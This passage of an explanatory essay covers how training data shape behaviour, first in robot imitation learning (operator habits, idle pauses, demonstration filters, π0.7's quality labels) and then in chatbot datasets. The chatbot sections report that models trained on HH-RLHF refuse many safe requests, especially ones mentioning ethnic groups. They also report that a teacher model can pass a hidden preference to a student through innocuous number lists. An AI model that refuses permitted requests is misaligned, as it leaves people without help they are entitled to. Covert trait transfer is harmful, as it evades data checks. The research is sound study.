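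| Operators | Demonstrations | Success, plain cloning | Success, cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate pair | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The weaker operators' demonstrations took longer and trained worse robots. When the inexperienced pair's recordings were added to the experienced pair's, plain cloning succeeded less often, but a model that also uses earlier steps succeeded more often. Whether a demonstration is bad therefore depends partly on the model trained on it. With two people in each group, the results also can't separate skill from personal style.

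The control device can matter as much as the operator. *Hardware-as-Regularization* (Ichiwara, Kaida and Ishida, 2026) studies a leader arm, a small copy of the robot that the operator moves by hand. The arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to put the hand at a given position and angle. The elbow can therefore move while the hand does the same thing, and it ends up in a different place in each recording. The researchers fitted the joints with 3D-printed springs that pull them towards a chosen posture.

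One expert operator recorded the same number of demonstrations with and without the springs. Robots trained on the sprung arm's data stacked blocks in 73.3% of 30 trials, compared with 36.7% for those trained on the plain arm's data. On an easier placing task, the success rates were 96.7% and 53.3%. The operator used the plain arm last, so practice should have favoured it. This is good evidence that the device affected how well the robots performed, though it comes from one operator and one type of policy.

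Different devices can also complement each other. In their earlier comparison of hand-guiding, virtual reality and a joystick-like controller, Li and colleagues found that hand-guided recordings were more consistent and teleoperated ones more varied. On the two tasks where they mixed both kinds, success improved by an average of 20% over the single-device baselines.

### Learning to wait

Operators often pause before they start moving, and a robot can learn that pause. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, recorded one operator picking up a green ball with a low-cost arm. A typical demonstration began with 2.8 seconds of stillness. After training on these recordings, a model called Diffusion Policy never started moving in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the still opening from every demonstration and retrained the model, it failed to start in 15 of 150 trials. A control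 model trained on the uncut data at that later stage failed to start in 9 of 10 trials, so a change in the robot is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The outcome also depends on the model. SmolVLA, another robot model, failed to start in 94 of 200 trials after training on the uncut recordings, while ACT and π0.5 started in all 610 of their trials. ACT may have avoided this failure because it carries out 3.3 seconds of planned actions before its next observation, which is long enough to get past the typical pause. But π0.5 plans in batches of the same length as SmolVLA's, so batch length can't be the whole explanation. Two other Diffusion Policy models trained on uncut data also started in most trials.

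A system can wait much more than its demonstrators did. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a system that learned to play a video game by copying people. The people did nothing in 35% of recorded steps, but early versions trained to copy them often did nothing in more than 95%. This was probably caused by the same inertia problem that left simulated cars standing still.

Developers now routinely remove idle steps from robot data. *MolmoAct2* (2026) used DROID, a large public collection of robot-arm recordings, but kept only continuous stretches of movement lasting at least a second. *SCAP* (2026) drops a step if every joint moves less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper moves less than a tenth of a millimetre. Cowling also cites a finding by OpenVLA's developers that their robot model froze until they filtered near-zero actions out of its training data.

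Small movements can be useful. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that robots tend to get stuck where a task requires precision. Filtering out small actions while also running more steps before replanning reduced this idling but could make the robots worse at the task.

In *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish pauses from careful slowing. Their method keeps frames at roughly equal steps, measured by both distance moved and changes in velocity. This removes almost all of a pause but preserves the braking before a delicate contact. Compared with keeping every third frame, the method raised success on a block-stacking task from 48.6% to 72.2%. When they halved the weight on changes in velocity, success fell to 45.8%, probably because the method then discarded too much of the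 careful approach.

The researchers also mixed recordings from three operators while keeping the total at 150. Success fell from 48.6% to 22.2% when they used every third frame, and from 72.2% to 45.8% when they used their method. In both cases, mixing operators led to 19 fewer successes in 72 trials. The method therefore raised success by about the same amount with or without mixing and did not reduce the absolute loss from mixing, although the researchers conclude that it compensates for differences between operators.

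### Pay and acceptance rules

People are now paid to demonstrate tasks for robots. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (roughly, "I teach robots for 120 yuan a day"), from October 2026, describes data collectors in China who fold clothes, make beds and wash dishes for about $17 a day. Some leave within a month. TMTPost's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料*, a first-hand account from July, describes eight hours of housework a day and workers "selling" their body data by the second. Both articles mention quality checks before training. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) reports that one operator in the United States can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

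The effects of these conditions on the recordings are mostly conjecture. An operator paid per accepted demonstration would have a reason to hurry, which might shorten detours but also encourage carelessness. Payment by recorded time would reward slowness, and a fixed daily wage would reward neither speed nor slowness. Fatigue may also affect the recordings. In the Maniformer team's tests, people using virtual-reality headsets reported discomfort after an average of 19 minutes, compared with 62 minutes for ordinary screens, but the team didn't test whether tired operators record worse demonstrations. A collector could test these effects by randomly assigning the same operators to different pay rules or shift lengths and comparing the robots trained on their data.

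The team reports that, with five to seven weeks of practice, six operators went from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030. A successful demonstration with a detour counts as much in these figures as a direct one. If a collector accepts every success, all its demonstrations carry the same label, so conditioning on success can't favour the direct ones. The team recommends also checking path length, continuity and duration before accepting a demonstration. Another option is to keep flawed demonstrations and label their quality for the model.

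### Finding flawed demonstrations automatically

Nobody can watch 200,000 hours of recordings closely, so researchers have proposed scores that rank demonstrations automatically. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven of them in a simulated pick-and-place task. Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations and calculated the scores without using information about which ones were damaged. Some had subtle defects, such as shaky movements or a missing ending. In a separate test, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way.

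The detection figures below give the chance that a score ranks a random clean demonstration above a random damaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how often a robot succeeded after training on the demonstrations that each score kept in the early-release test:

| Score | Detection, subtle defects | Detection, early release | Robot's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to nearby trajectories | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
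| Agreement with the average trajectory | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Unusual action statistics | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Variety of actions | 0.00 | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |

Without any filtering, the robot succeeded 36.0% of the time, and with perfect filtering 62.7%. The first two scores in the table look at where the arm went, and the other three only at its actions. None of the action-based scores helped with the early release. The smoothness score even tended to prefer the damaged demonstrations, since a robot can drop an object while moving smoothly. The best score closed 12 of the 27 points between no filtering and perfect filtering. (Bedi calls this a third of the gap, but it is about 45%.)

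Bedi's explanation for the difference between the two kinds of defect fits the detour results. Random shaking tends to average out across demonstrations, but a specific wrong action at a specific point doesn't. The study is limited to one simple simulated task and three training runs per condition. Bedi also chose the defects so that one kind would show in the actions and the other only in the trajectory, so action-based scores failed partly because of how the study was set up. The more useful finding is that the second score detected early releases fairly well, but filtering with it barely improved the robot.

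*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) reports much better results. Its method breaks the hand's path into slow and fast oscillations, adds up the power of those oscillations and discards the demonstrations with the highest totals. Scoring a dataset takes about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two other methods. Across eight simulated comparisons, discarding half the data raised average success from 58% to 74%, slightly above the 72% achieved by selecting demonstrations according to the operators' known skill.

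In another experiment, five older adults taught a robot to open a microwave. Discarding 40% of each person's demonstrations raised the robot's average success rate from 15% to 38%. The rate rose for all five participants, but for one it rose only from 10% to 15%, while a rival method reached 35%.

It is less clear why the score works. The published formula adds up the power at all frequencies. By Parseval's theorem, a standard result in signal processing, this total depends on the positions the hand visited, not their order. Shuffling the frames of a smooth recording would make it jerky but leave its score the same. Unless the researchers' code departs from the formula, the score must be measuring something other than smoothness. That may well be duration, since weaker operators take longer and longer recordings add more positions to the total. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with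 path length and jerk. Ranking the same demonstrations by duration alone would test this explanation.

The two studies are compatible because they concern different flaws. Sojib and colleagues worked with hesitant, erratic beginners and acknowledge that a smooth but failed demonstration could pass their filter. In Bedi's early-release test, a demonstration's duration carried no information about whether it was damaged.

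### Filtering the data or repairing the system

Filtering takes little work and can be applied to existing recordings, but it can only choose among them. If every operator works with the same delay, there are no clean demonstrations to keep. Recordings from the plain leader arm trained much worse robots than those from the sprung arm, but a filter based on smoothness would not have flagged them because they were at least as smooth. Filtering can also remove useful data, such as the weaker operators' demonstrations that improved the model with memory.

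Repairing the system prevents the flaw in every later recording and can also save time. The parts for the sprung arm cost about $105, and the improved controls for the floor-picking task more than halved the time per demonstration. On this evidence, a collector about to record a large new dataset should fix the equipment first and use filters for the flaws that remain. But repair can't improve existing recordings, and it also influences how the robot behaves. A robot trained with the sprung arm will tend to hold its elbow where the springs pulled it, although somebody at least chose that posture.

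The evidence that better controls reduce the robots' detours is also incomplete. The Maniformer team hasn't yet compared robots trained on data from its old and improved controls under the same budget, and lists this as future work. The comparison would show how many of the detours come from the equipment and how many the operators would have made anyway.

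## A robot model told the quality of each demonstration

Filtering demonstrations and repairing the equipment both aim to keep detours and fumbles out of the training data. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, leaves many of them in and tells the model which recordings are flawed. Its robot model π0.7, announced in April 2026, combines imitation learning with conditioning. It learns to predict the recorded actions given a description of how well each recording went.

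π0.7 is a successor to π0.5, the model that reproduced its operators' detours in the Maniformer experiment. It takes written instructions and up to four camera views, and plans 50 steps of movement at a time, which is one second on most of the company's robots.

### The recordings and their labels

The training data that Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe include failed demonstrations and successful ones with many mistakes. They also include runs by the company's earlier models, recorded while engineers were testing them or improving them with reinforcement learning. As Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement, explains, such runs would ordinarily risk teaching the model to perform worse. The labels are meant to prevent this:

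| Label | What it describes | What the company requests in use |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Length of the whole episode, in bins of 500 steps | The 15th percentile of lengths for that task |
| Quality | A person's score for the whole episode, from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | A person's judgement of whether a segment contains an error, such as a failed grasp | No mistake |

At 50 steps per second, each speed bin covers ten seconds. An episode of between 1,750 and 2,250 steps gets the label "2000", which corresponds to about 40 seconds. Requesting the 15th percentile means asking the robot to finish faster than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

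During training, the engineers remove all three labels from 15% of the examples, and also remove each label separately 5% of the time. If these removals are independent, about 73% of examples keep all three labels. The model therefore learns to act with any combination of labels, including none. Without labels, it imitates the whole mixture of good and bad recordings.

Using earlier models as demonstrators gives habits a second way into the data. If an earlier model picked up a habit from human operators, its own runs probably contain that habit too. If so, deleting the operators' recordings would not fully remove the habit.

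### How guidance strengthens a request

π0.7 generates movements by starting from random noise and adjusting it in five steps towards more probable actions. A technique called classifier-free guidance can exaggerate the effect of the labels on these adjustments. Each one then follows

∇ log π(a|o,C) + β [∇ log π(a|o,C) − ∇ log π(a|o,C₀)]

In this equation, a is the planned sequence of actions, o is what the robot has recently observed, C is the full prompt, and C₀ is the prompt without the labels. ∇ gives the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. The bracket is the difference the labels make, and β sets how much of that difference to add again. Ai and colleagues used β values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2.

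The algebra that Frans and colleagues worked out shows what this does in the ideal case. The robot samples actions in proportion to

π(a|o,C₀) × P(labels|o,a)¹⁺ᵝ

This is the earlier formula for exaggerating a label, with w equal to 1 + β. Ordinary conditioning corresponds to β = 0.

Suppose 20% of the demonstrations of a movement contain a detour. Graders give the top score of 5 to 30% of the direct demonstrations and 10% of those with detours. Asking for quality 5 lowers the share of detours from 20% to 7.7%, and guidance with β = 1.7 lowers it to 1.3%.

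### Training on worse laundry

To test the labels, Ai and colleagues rated human operators' recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality. They made four training sets, containing the top 30%, top 50%, top 80% and all of the recordings. They then trained two models from scratch on each set, one with labels and one without.

The labelled models kept improving as the sets grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. The unlabelled models could get worse. The mixture formula predicts this decline, because adding poor folds increases their share of what an unlabelled model imitates.

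Filtering and labelling worked about equally well in the simulated tasks that Omori and colleagues studied, but here labelling everything beat keeping only the top 30%. One likely reason is that poor recordings show the shirt in awkward positions that a skilled operator avoids, and the robot may need to recover from them. However, the larger sets differed in size as well as quality, so the experiment can't separate the effect of additional variety from the effect of having more recordings.

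Ai and colleagues also trained a version of π0.7 without the labels, and it did worse than the full model on all four difficult tasks they tested: folding T-shirts and shorts, folding button-up shirts, making espresso and assembling boxes. The gap was largest in throughput, the number of successes per hour, which makes sense because one of the labels is speed. A version trained with labels but without the earlier models' runs also did worse than the full model on every task, so the labels and the additional data both mattered.

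These experiments compare separately trained models. A more direct test would be to ask a single model for quality 1, then 3, then 5, and check whether its folds improve. That would show whether the robot is responding to the request or whether the labels mainly helped it learn.

An outside study suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the details. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, added quality scores from 1 to 5 to 5,000 simulated demonstrations, following π0.7's format. They trained three robot models on these, fine-tuned them on 24 other tasks and asked for quality 5:

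| Model | Success, plain cloning | Success, asked for quality 5 |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% |

With three training runs per model, conditioning beat plain cloning in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. For X-VLA, discarding the worse half of the data worked better than labelling it. On a real robot, conditioning raised success only from 31.7% to 32.5%, with five tasks improving and four getting worse.

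This is weaker support for labels than the laundry experiment, but doesn't contradict it. Yan and colleagues had far less data and used only a quality score, which a program calculated from how steadily the robot made progress. They also gave every demonstration in the fine-tuning stage a score of 5, so at that stage the score no longer separated good demonstrations from bad ones.

### The graders' standards

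Conditioning on quality makes the robot depend less on how the average operator worked and more on what the graders thought good work looked like, which is another source of unchosen behaviour. Ai and colleagues define the quality score only as "task execution quality", which leaves much to the grader's judgement. One grader might give a 5 to a quick fold with a slightly crooked sleeve, and another might give it to a slow, perfect one.

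The rubrics for testing the finished robot show how much standards can vary between tasks. A robot driving through a door loses a point for bumping the doorway. One peeling a vegetable earns points for how much skin it removes, but loses none for removing flesh too. One folding a T-shirt succeeds if the shirt is folded and properly stacked, however hard the robot pulls on the fabric. If the people who graded the training data used similar standards, asking for quality 5 would do little to make the robot gentle with clothes.

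Other researchers use different standards. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared clips of successful robot movements. The researchers told them to consider whether the movement was reasonable, stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. A robot trained on those judgements could learn to favour safe movements, which a grader who looked only at the result would have ignored.

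Graders can also misjudge a demonstration. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The demonstration succeeds, so a grader could reasonably give it a 5, but the spoon may slip when a robot copies the grip. Even experts find such problems hard to spot.

Even when quality scores are automated, somebody still decides what they measure. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) conditions a robot model on quality estimates that another model learned from past recordings. Yan and colleagues' program measures progress towards the goal, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a correlation of 0.53 across 50 demonstrations). The researchers note that the program may undervalue necessary preparation and recovery, and that it doesn't explicitly measure safety.

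The speed label doesn't need a grader, but it has a similar problem, because an episode can be short for good or bad reasons. The operator may have been skilled or may have skipped a check, or the shirt may have started out flat. Asking for a fast episode could therefore discourage slow but useful movements, such as looking for the hidden block in the Maniformer team's experiment. Asking for no mistakes would counteract this only if the graders counted reaching with the wrong arm as a mistake.

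More companies' standards are now shaping these models. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers, who can fine-tune them on their own data (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*). The robot's behavior then also reflects the habits of the developers' operators and the developers' judgments about which recordings to keep.

### Habits that nobody labelled

The theory of conditioning predicts that a habit the labels don't measure will stay near its base rate unless it correlates with something they do measure. For π0.7 this is an inference, since the laundry and dexterity experiments measured how well and how fast the robot worked but didn't track such habits.

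The quality labels are likely to correlate with other features of the demonstrations, because they partly identify the operator. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices tend to move more slowly, make more errors and produce less stable demonstrations than experts. Asking for a fast, excellent and error-free episode therefore gives more weight to experienced operators, including anything else they do differently. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* reports that experienced operators more often move several parts of the robot at once, while novices tend to move one at a time. A robot asked for speed would probably also move several parts at once, which is efficient but might be harder for people nearby to predict.

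Guidance would amplify these correlations along with the intended ones. Suppose operators start with the left sleeve in 20% of shirt-folding demonstrations, and graders give 40% of all demonstrations a 5. In one dataset, the left-sleeve start is equally common at every score. In another, it appears in 35% of the demonstrations with a 5 and 10% of the rest, perhaps because a few skilled operators prefer it. The formula predicts how often the robot would start with the left sleeve:

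| Dataset | No labels in the prompt | Quality 5, β = 0 | Quality 5, β = 1.3 | Quality 5, β = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit unrelated to score | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Habit more common at top score | 20% | 35% | 59% | 74% |

In the second dataset, a minority habit becomes the robot's usual behaviour, even though nobody asked for it and it may not improve the fold.

Engineers could test this with a variant of the Maniformer team's detour experiment. They would tell operators which sleeve to start with, choosing the left at random in a fifth of the demonstrations, so that the habit was unrelated to skill. Graders would score the recordings without knowing about the experiment. The engineers would then build both datasets by selecting from these recordings, train a model on each, and count left-sleeve starts at several values of β. A third model would receive an extra label for the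 starting sleeve. If the inference is right, the first model will start with the left sleeve about 20% of the time at every β, the second will do so more often as β grows, and the third will start with the sleeve named in the prompt.

Unlabelled habits don't always carry over to a robot with a different body. On the small robots that supplied most of π0.7's folding data, operators often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. When Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts on a much larger and heavier pair of arms, for which they had no folding data, it used a vertical grasp, which suits those arms better. None of the three labels describes the angle of a grasp. The new angle may have come from other tasks recorded on the large arms, in which case π0.7 replaced one set of operators' habits with another.

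### Telling the robot to do the opposite

The best reply to the worry about unlabelled habits is that people can tell the robot what to do. But robots trained by imitation have often followed instructions poorly. If the data always show the same behaviour in a given scene, a model can predict the actions without using the instruction, and it may then ignore an instruction to do something else. Ai and colleagues designed two tests of whether π0.7 could overcome such a habit.

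In the company's recordings of clearing a table, the robot always puts rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub for washing. In the "Reverse Bussing" test, the researchers told it to put seven dishes and utensils in the rubbish and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. In the other test, "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", they told it to move a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge. The company had recorded the task from fridge to microwave but had no data in the other direction.

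The earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did much better. On the microwave task, it needed help from generated goal images. A second model, which started out as an image generator trained on web data, takes the current scene and the next instruction and generates a picture of how the scene should look after that step. π0.7 then moves the robot to make the scene match the picture. It gets a new picture when the instruction changes or after four seconds.

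The results are consistent with the rule that conditioning can't produce an action whose base rate is zero, because that rule applies only to an ideal imitator that treats each situation separately. A neural network shares what it learns between situations, so it can combine "open the fridge" from one recording with "put the plate inside" from another. An instruction can therefore produce behaviour that selecting among recordings of the same task could not.

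It is uncertain how new the behaviour was, because Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large and varied to establish which tasks are absent from it. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* raises the same doubt about another Physical Intelligence example, in which π0.7 loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company described the closest recordings as quite different from the task, but in one of them a robot arm opens an air fryer and places a bottle inside. Similar recordings may have helped with the microwave. This uncertainty matters less for the question of habits, because the robot still followed the instruction instead of doing what was usual in that scene.

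People can only use instructions to override habits they have noticed. Everybody knows that dishes don't normally go in the rubbish, so it was easy to design a test that reverses the rule. An owner who has never thought about which sleeve a robot folds first, or how close its arm passes to a child, won't tell it to do otherwise. Some habits are also hard to put into words. Ai and colleagues give the look of a neatly folded T-shirt as an example, and use goal images partly for this reason. But the image model learned from robot recordings, videos of people and web images, so what its images show as a neat fold also comes from data.

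Overriding a robot's habits can also remove useful ones. Most people would want a household robot to hesitate before throwing away the plates. The earlier models' habit of putting dishes in the tub gave some protection against a careless or malicious instruction to do so. π0.7 follows such instructions more faithfully, so its developers can rely less on the operators' good sense and have to decide which instructions the robot should refuse.

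## What audits find in the conversations that train chatbots

Like the robot makers who have people score demonstrations, chatbot developers train their models partly on other people's judgements of good work. Some of the datasets are public, so researchers can count what is in them or train models on altered copies. Counting a dataset's contents is a poor way to predict what a model trained on it will do.

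### Example answers and comparisons

An example answer is an ordinary demonstration: the model learns to reproduce the answer that somebody wrote to a message. In a preference comparison, a worker reads two answers to the same message and picks one, and training makes the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to build a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on them directly, with a setting β that controls how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. If workers' choices follow the statistical model behind DPO, ideal training gives

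new odds of A over B = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the chance that a worker picks answer A over answer B. With β at 0.1, a 60% preference multiplies the odds by about 58.

If 30% of the answers in a dataset contain an apology, a model that imitates them perfectly will apologise 30% of the time. If the dataset consists of comparisons between two answers, that percentage matters much less than how often workers chose the answer with an apology when the other had none. If they chose it half the time, training won't change the model's odds of apologising, however many apologies the dataset contains.

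### Counting values in the text

In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues tried to measure which human values these datasets contain. They searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and related fields for the phrase "human value", assigned each paper a human value based on its main theme, and merged similar values into seven groups. Five annotators then used these groups to label 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons published by Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. On a shared set of 200 conversations, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

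The researchers trained a classifier on these labels. It was right about 80% of the time, and they applied it to all of HH-RLHF and to two other datasets. OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons contain pairs of answers to factual questions, of which the researchers used one answer per pair. Alpaca GPT-4-LLM contains example answers that GPT-4 wrote to 52,000 instructions. The table shows the two most common values overall and the rarest:

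| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

The labels "wisdom and knowledge" and "information seeking" dominate largely because each label covers the user's message as well as the answer, and people mostly ask chatbots for information. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking because the user wants to act on the answer. A question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge, even though the recorded answer, the United States military as a whole, isn't a branch.

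The smaller differences are unreliable. In the hand-labelled sample, information seeking was more common than wisdom (37% against 31%), but the classifier reversed the order. The 0.04% for justice in WebGPT amounts to about eight answers, far too few to measure with a classifier that is wrong a fifth of the time.

Obi and colleagues worry that models will handle questions of justice or well-being poorly because the data contain so few varied examples. That is plausible, but they didn't train a chatbot to test it. A label also doesn't establish that the answer upholds the value. In one conversation, a user asks how to make society worse for women, and the preferred answer suggests calling them "Wombo". The annotators filed this conversation under civility and tolerance, but a model that learned from it would become less civil.

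The figures for chosen and rejected answers may be nearly identical because both versions of a conversation contain the same question, which often determines the label. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the answers that differed. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that workers' choices had nothing to do with values. To find out which values the comparisons reward, researchers would have to label the two final answers separately and check which labels predict the workers' choices.

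### Preferred answers that nobody would recommend

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the same dataset, HH-RLHF, and also trained models on it. The dataset has two parts. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined to get more varied data. Some workers asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup.

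The researchers read 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmless part. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had picked them because the alternative was worse. One team member judged each answer, so the exact shares depend on individual judgment.

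They then trained three older models with no extensive safety training of their own. Each model first imitated the preferred answers and then went through DPO. One version learned from the helpful part alone and another from the full dataset. A third learned from a filtered dataset without any conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table gives the share of safe and unsafe requests that each model refused:

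| Model | Helpful part: safe / unsafe | Full dataset: safe / unsafe | Filtered dataset: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

Nobody could have predicted these results from the shares of acceptable and harmful answers. Nearly half of the preferred answers were harmful, yet training on them made the models refuse far more often. This is probably partly because comparisons reward an answer for being better than the alternative, even when both are bad.

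The measure of refusal also inflates the apparent improvement in safety. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in expressions of confusion. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues think the models learned this from the many preferred answers in which a model had failed. If so, some of the apparent harmlessness is a learned habit of expressing confusion.

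The models also refused safe requests more often when the requests mentioned certain groups. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". "Old" and "young" are overrepresented in the helpful part of the dataset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part. Training on the filtered dataset lowered refusals for almost all these terms. This is good evidence that the models inherited the association from the data, because changing the data changed the behaviour. But filtering also left fewer conversations to learn from, and refusals of unsafe requests fell too. Removing the same number of conversations at random would show how much of the drop came from the identity terms.

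More broadly, Chehbouni and colleagues criticize developers for coming to accept needless refusals for the sake of safety. Half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a chatbot asked how to kill someone can't both answer and refuse. But refusing an innocent question because it mentions an ethnic group makes nobody safer. The researchers also object to grouping privacy leaks, crime and bigotry under a single label, because these problems call for different remedies.

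### Where "delve" came from

Some traits are easier to trace because they are specific. Chatbots use certain words, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", far more often than people did before chatbots existed. One popular explanation is that chatbots learned the English of workers whom companies hire in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly more common.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had spiked in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT overused. They then searched texts from different varieties of English and did not find the words especially common in any variety. Most varieties had only about a million words of text, so the test could have missed modest differences in rare words. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that chatbots copied a dialect.

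Workers could also have spread these words by preferring answers that contained them, even if they never used the words themselves. A later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one before and one after training on human preferences. Both continued the same scientific abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 124.9 times in the later one's. The later version had also gone through other kinds of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the workers' choices.

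The researchers therefore recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where companies often hire such workers. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts of similar content and length, one of which contained many more of the words that the later Llama used more often. After the researchers excluded careless responses, 4,039 choices remained, and participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

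A 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by about 2.6 under the DPO formula with β at 0.1. This supports Juzek and Ward's idea that training can turn a barely noticeable preference into an obvious habit. But one round of training would need a preference of about 58% to produce the 29-fold rise in "underscore". Repeated rounds, stronger preferences among the real workers or another source could explain the rest of the rise.

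The evidence that workers' preferences contributed to word overuse is reasonable for the whole group of words but weak for "delve". The 2025 experiment left out abstracts containing "delve" because the word had become notorious. In the 2024 experiment, which was inconclusive overall, participants seemed wary of abstracts that opened with it. People who now associate the word with chatbots are poor stand-ins for workers who rated answers before it had that reputation. Without raters from other regions, it is also unclear whether the preference for the whole group of words is particular to the people companies hire. A company could settle much of this by retraining a model on comparisons in which chosen and rejected answers contain these words equally often.

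### A preference passed on through numbers

A reader who knows what to look for can find apologies and unusual words. But Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 (published in *Nature* in 2026) that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers instruct the demonstrator, a language model called the teacher, that it loves owls. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher continues a list beginning 192, 437, 362 with numbers beginning 654, 823, 571. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without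 showing it the instructions about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

A control student learns from numbers that the same model produced without special instructions. This rules out that training on any numbers would have the same effect. The original study also tested students whose teachers had other favourite animals. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that these students almost never named the target animal, with one or two exceptions.

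Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten animals and extended it to actors and politicians. The effect was strong in Alibaba's Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. In their most extreme example, a Qwen control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while a student trained on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher did so in about 78%. The effect was not consistent even in Qwen, where students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

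The effect depends heavily on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It appeared only with low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that take less computation to train, and was strongest at intermediate sizes. When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on about 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time.

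Feng and colleagues conclude that the effect isn't limited to adapters. More data strengthened it, and so did penalties that discourage large changes to a model, which some developers had hoped would keep unwanted traits out. However, the researchers reported each setup at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than how strong it usually is.

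### Why the starting model matters

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a theorem from the original paper: if a student and teacher start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

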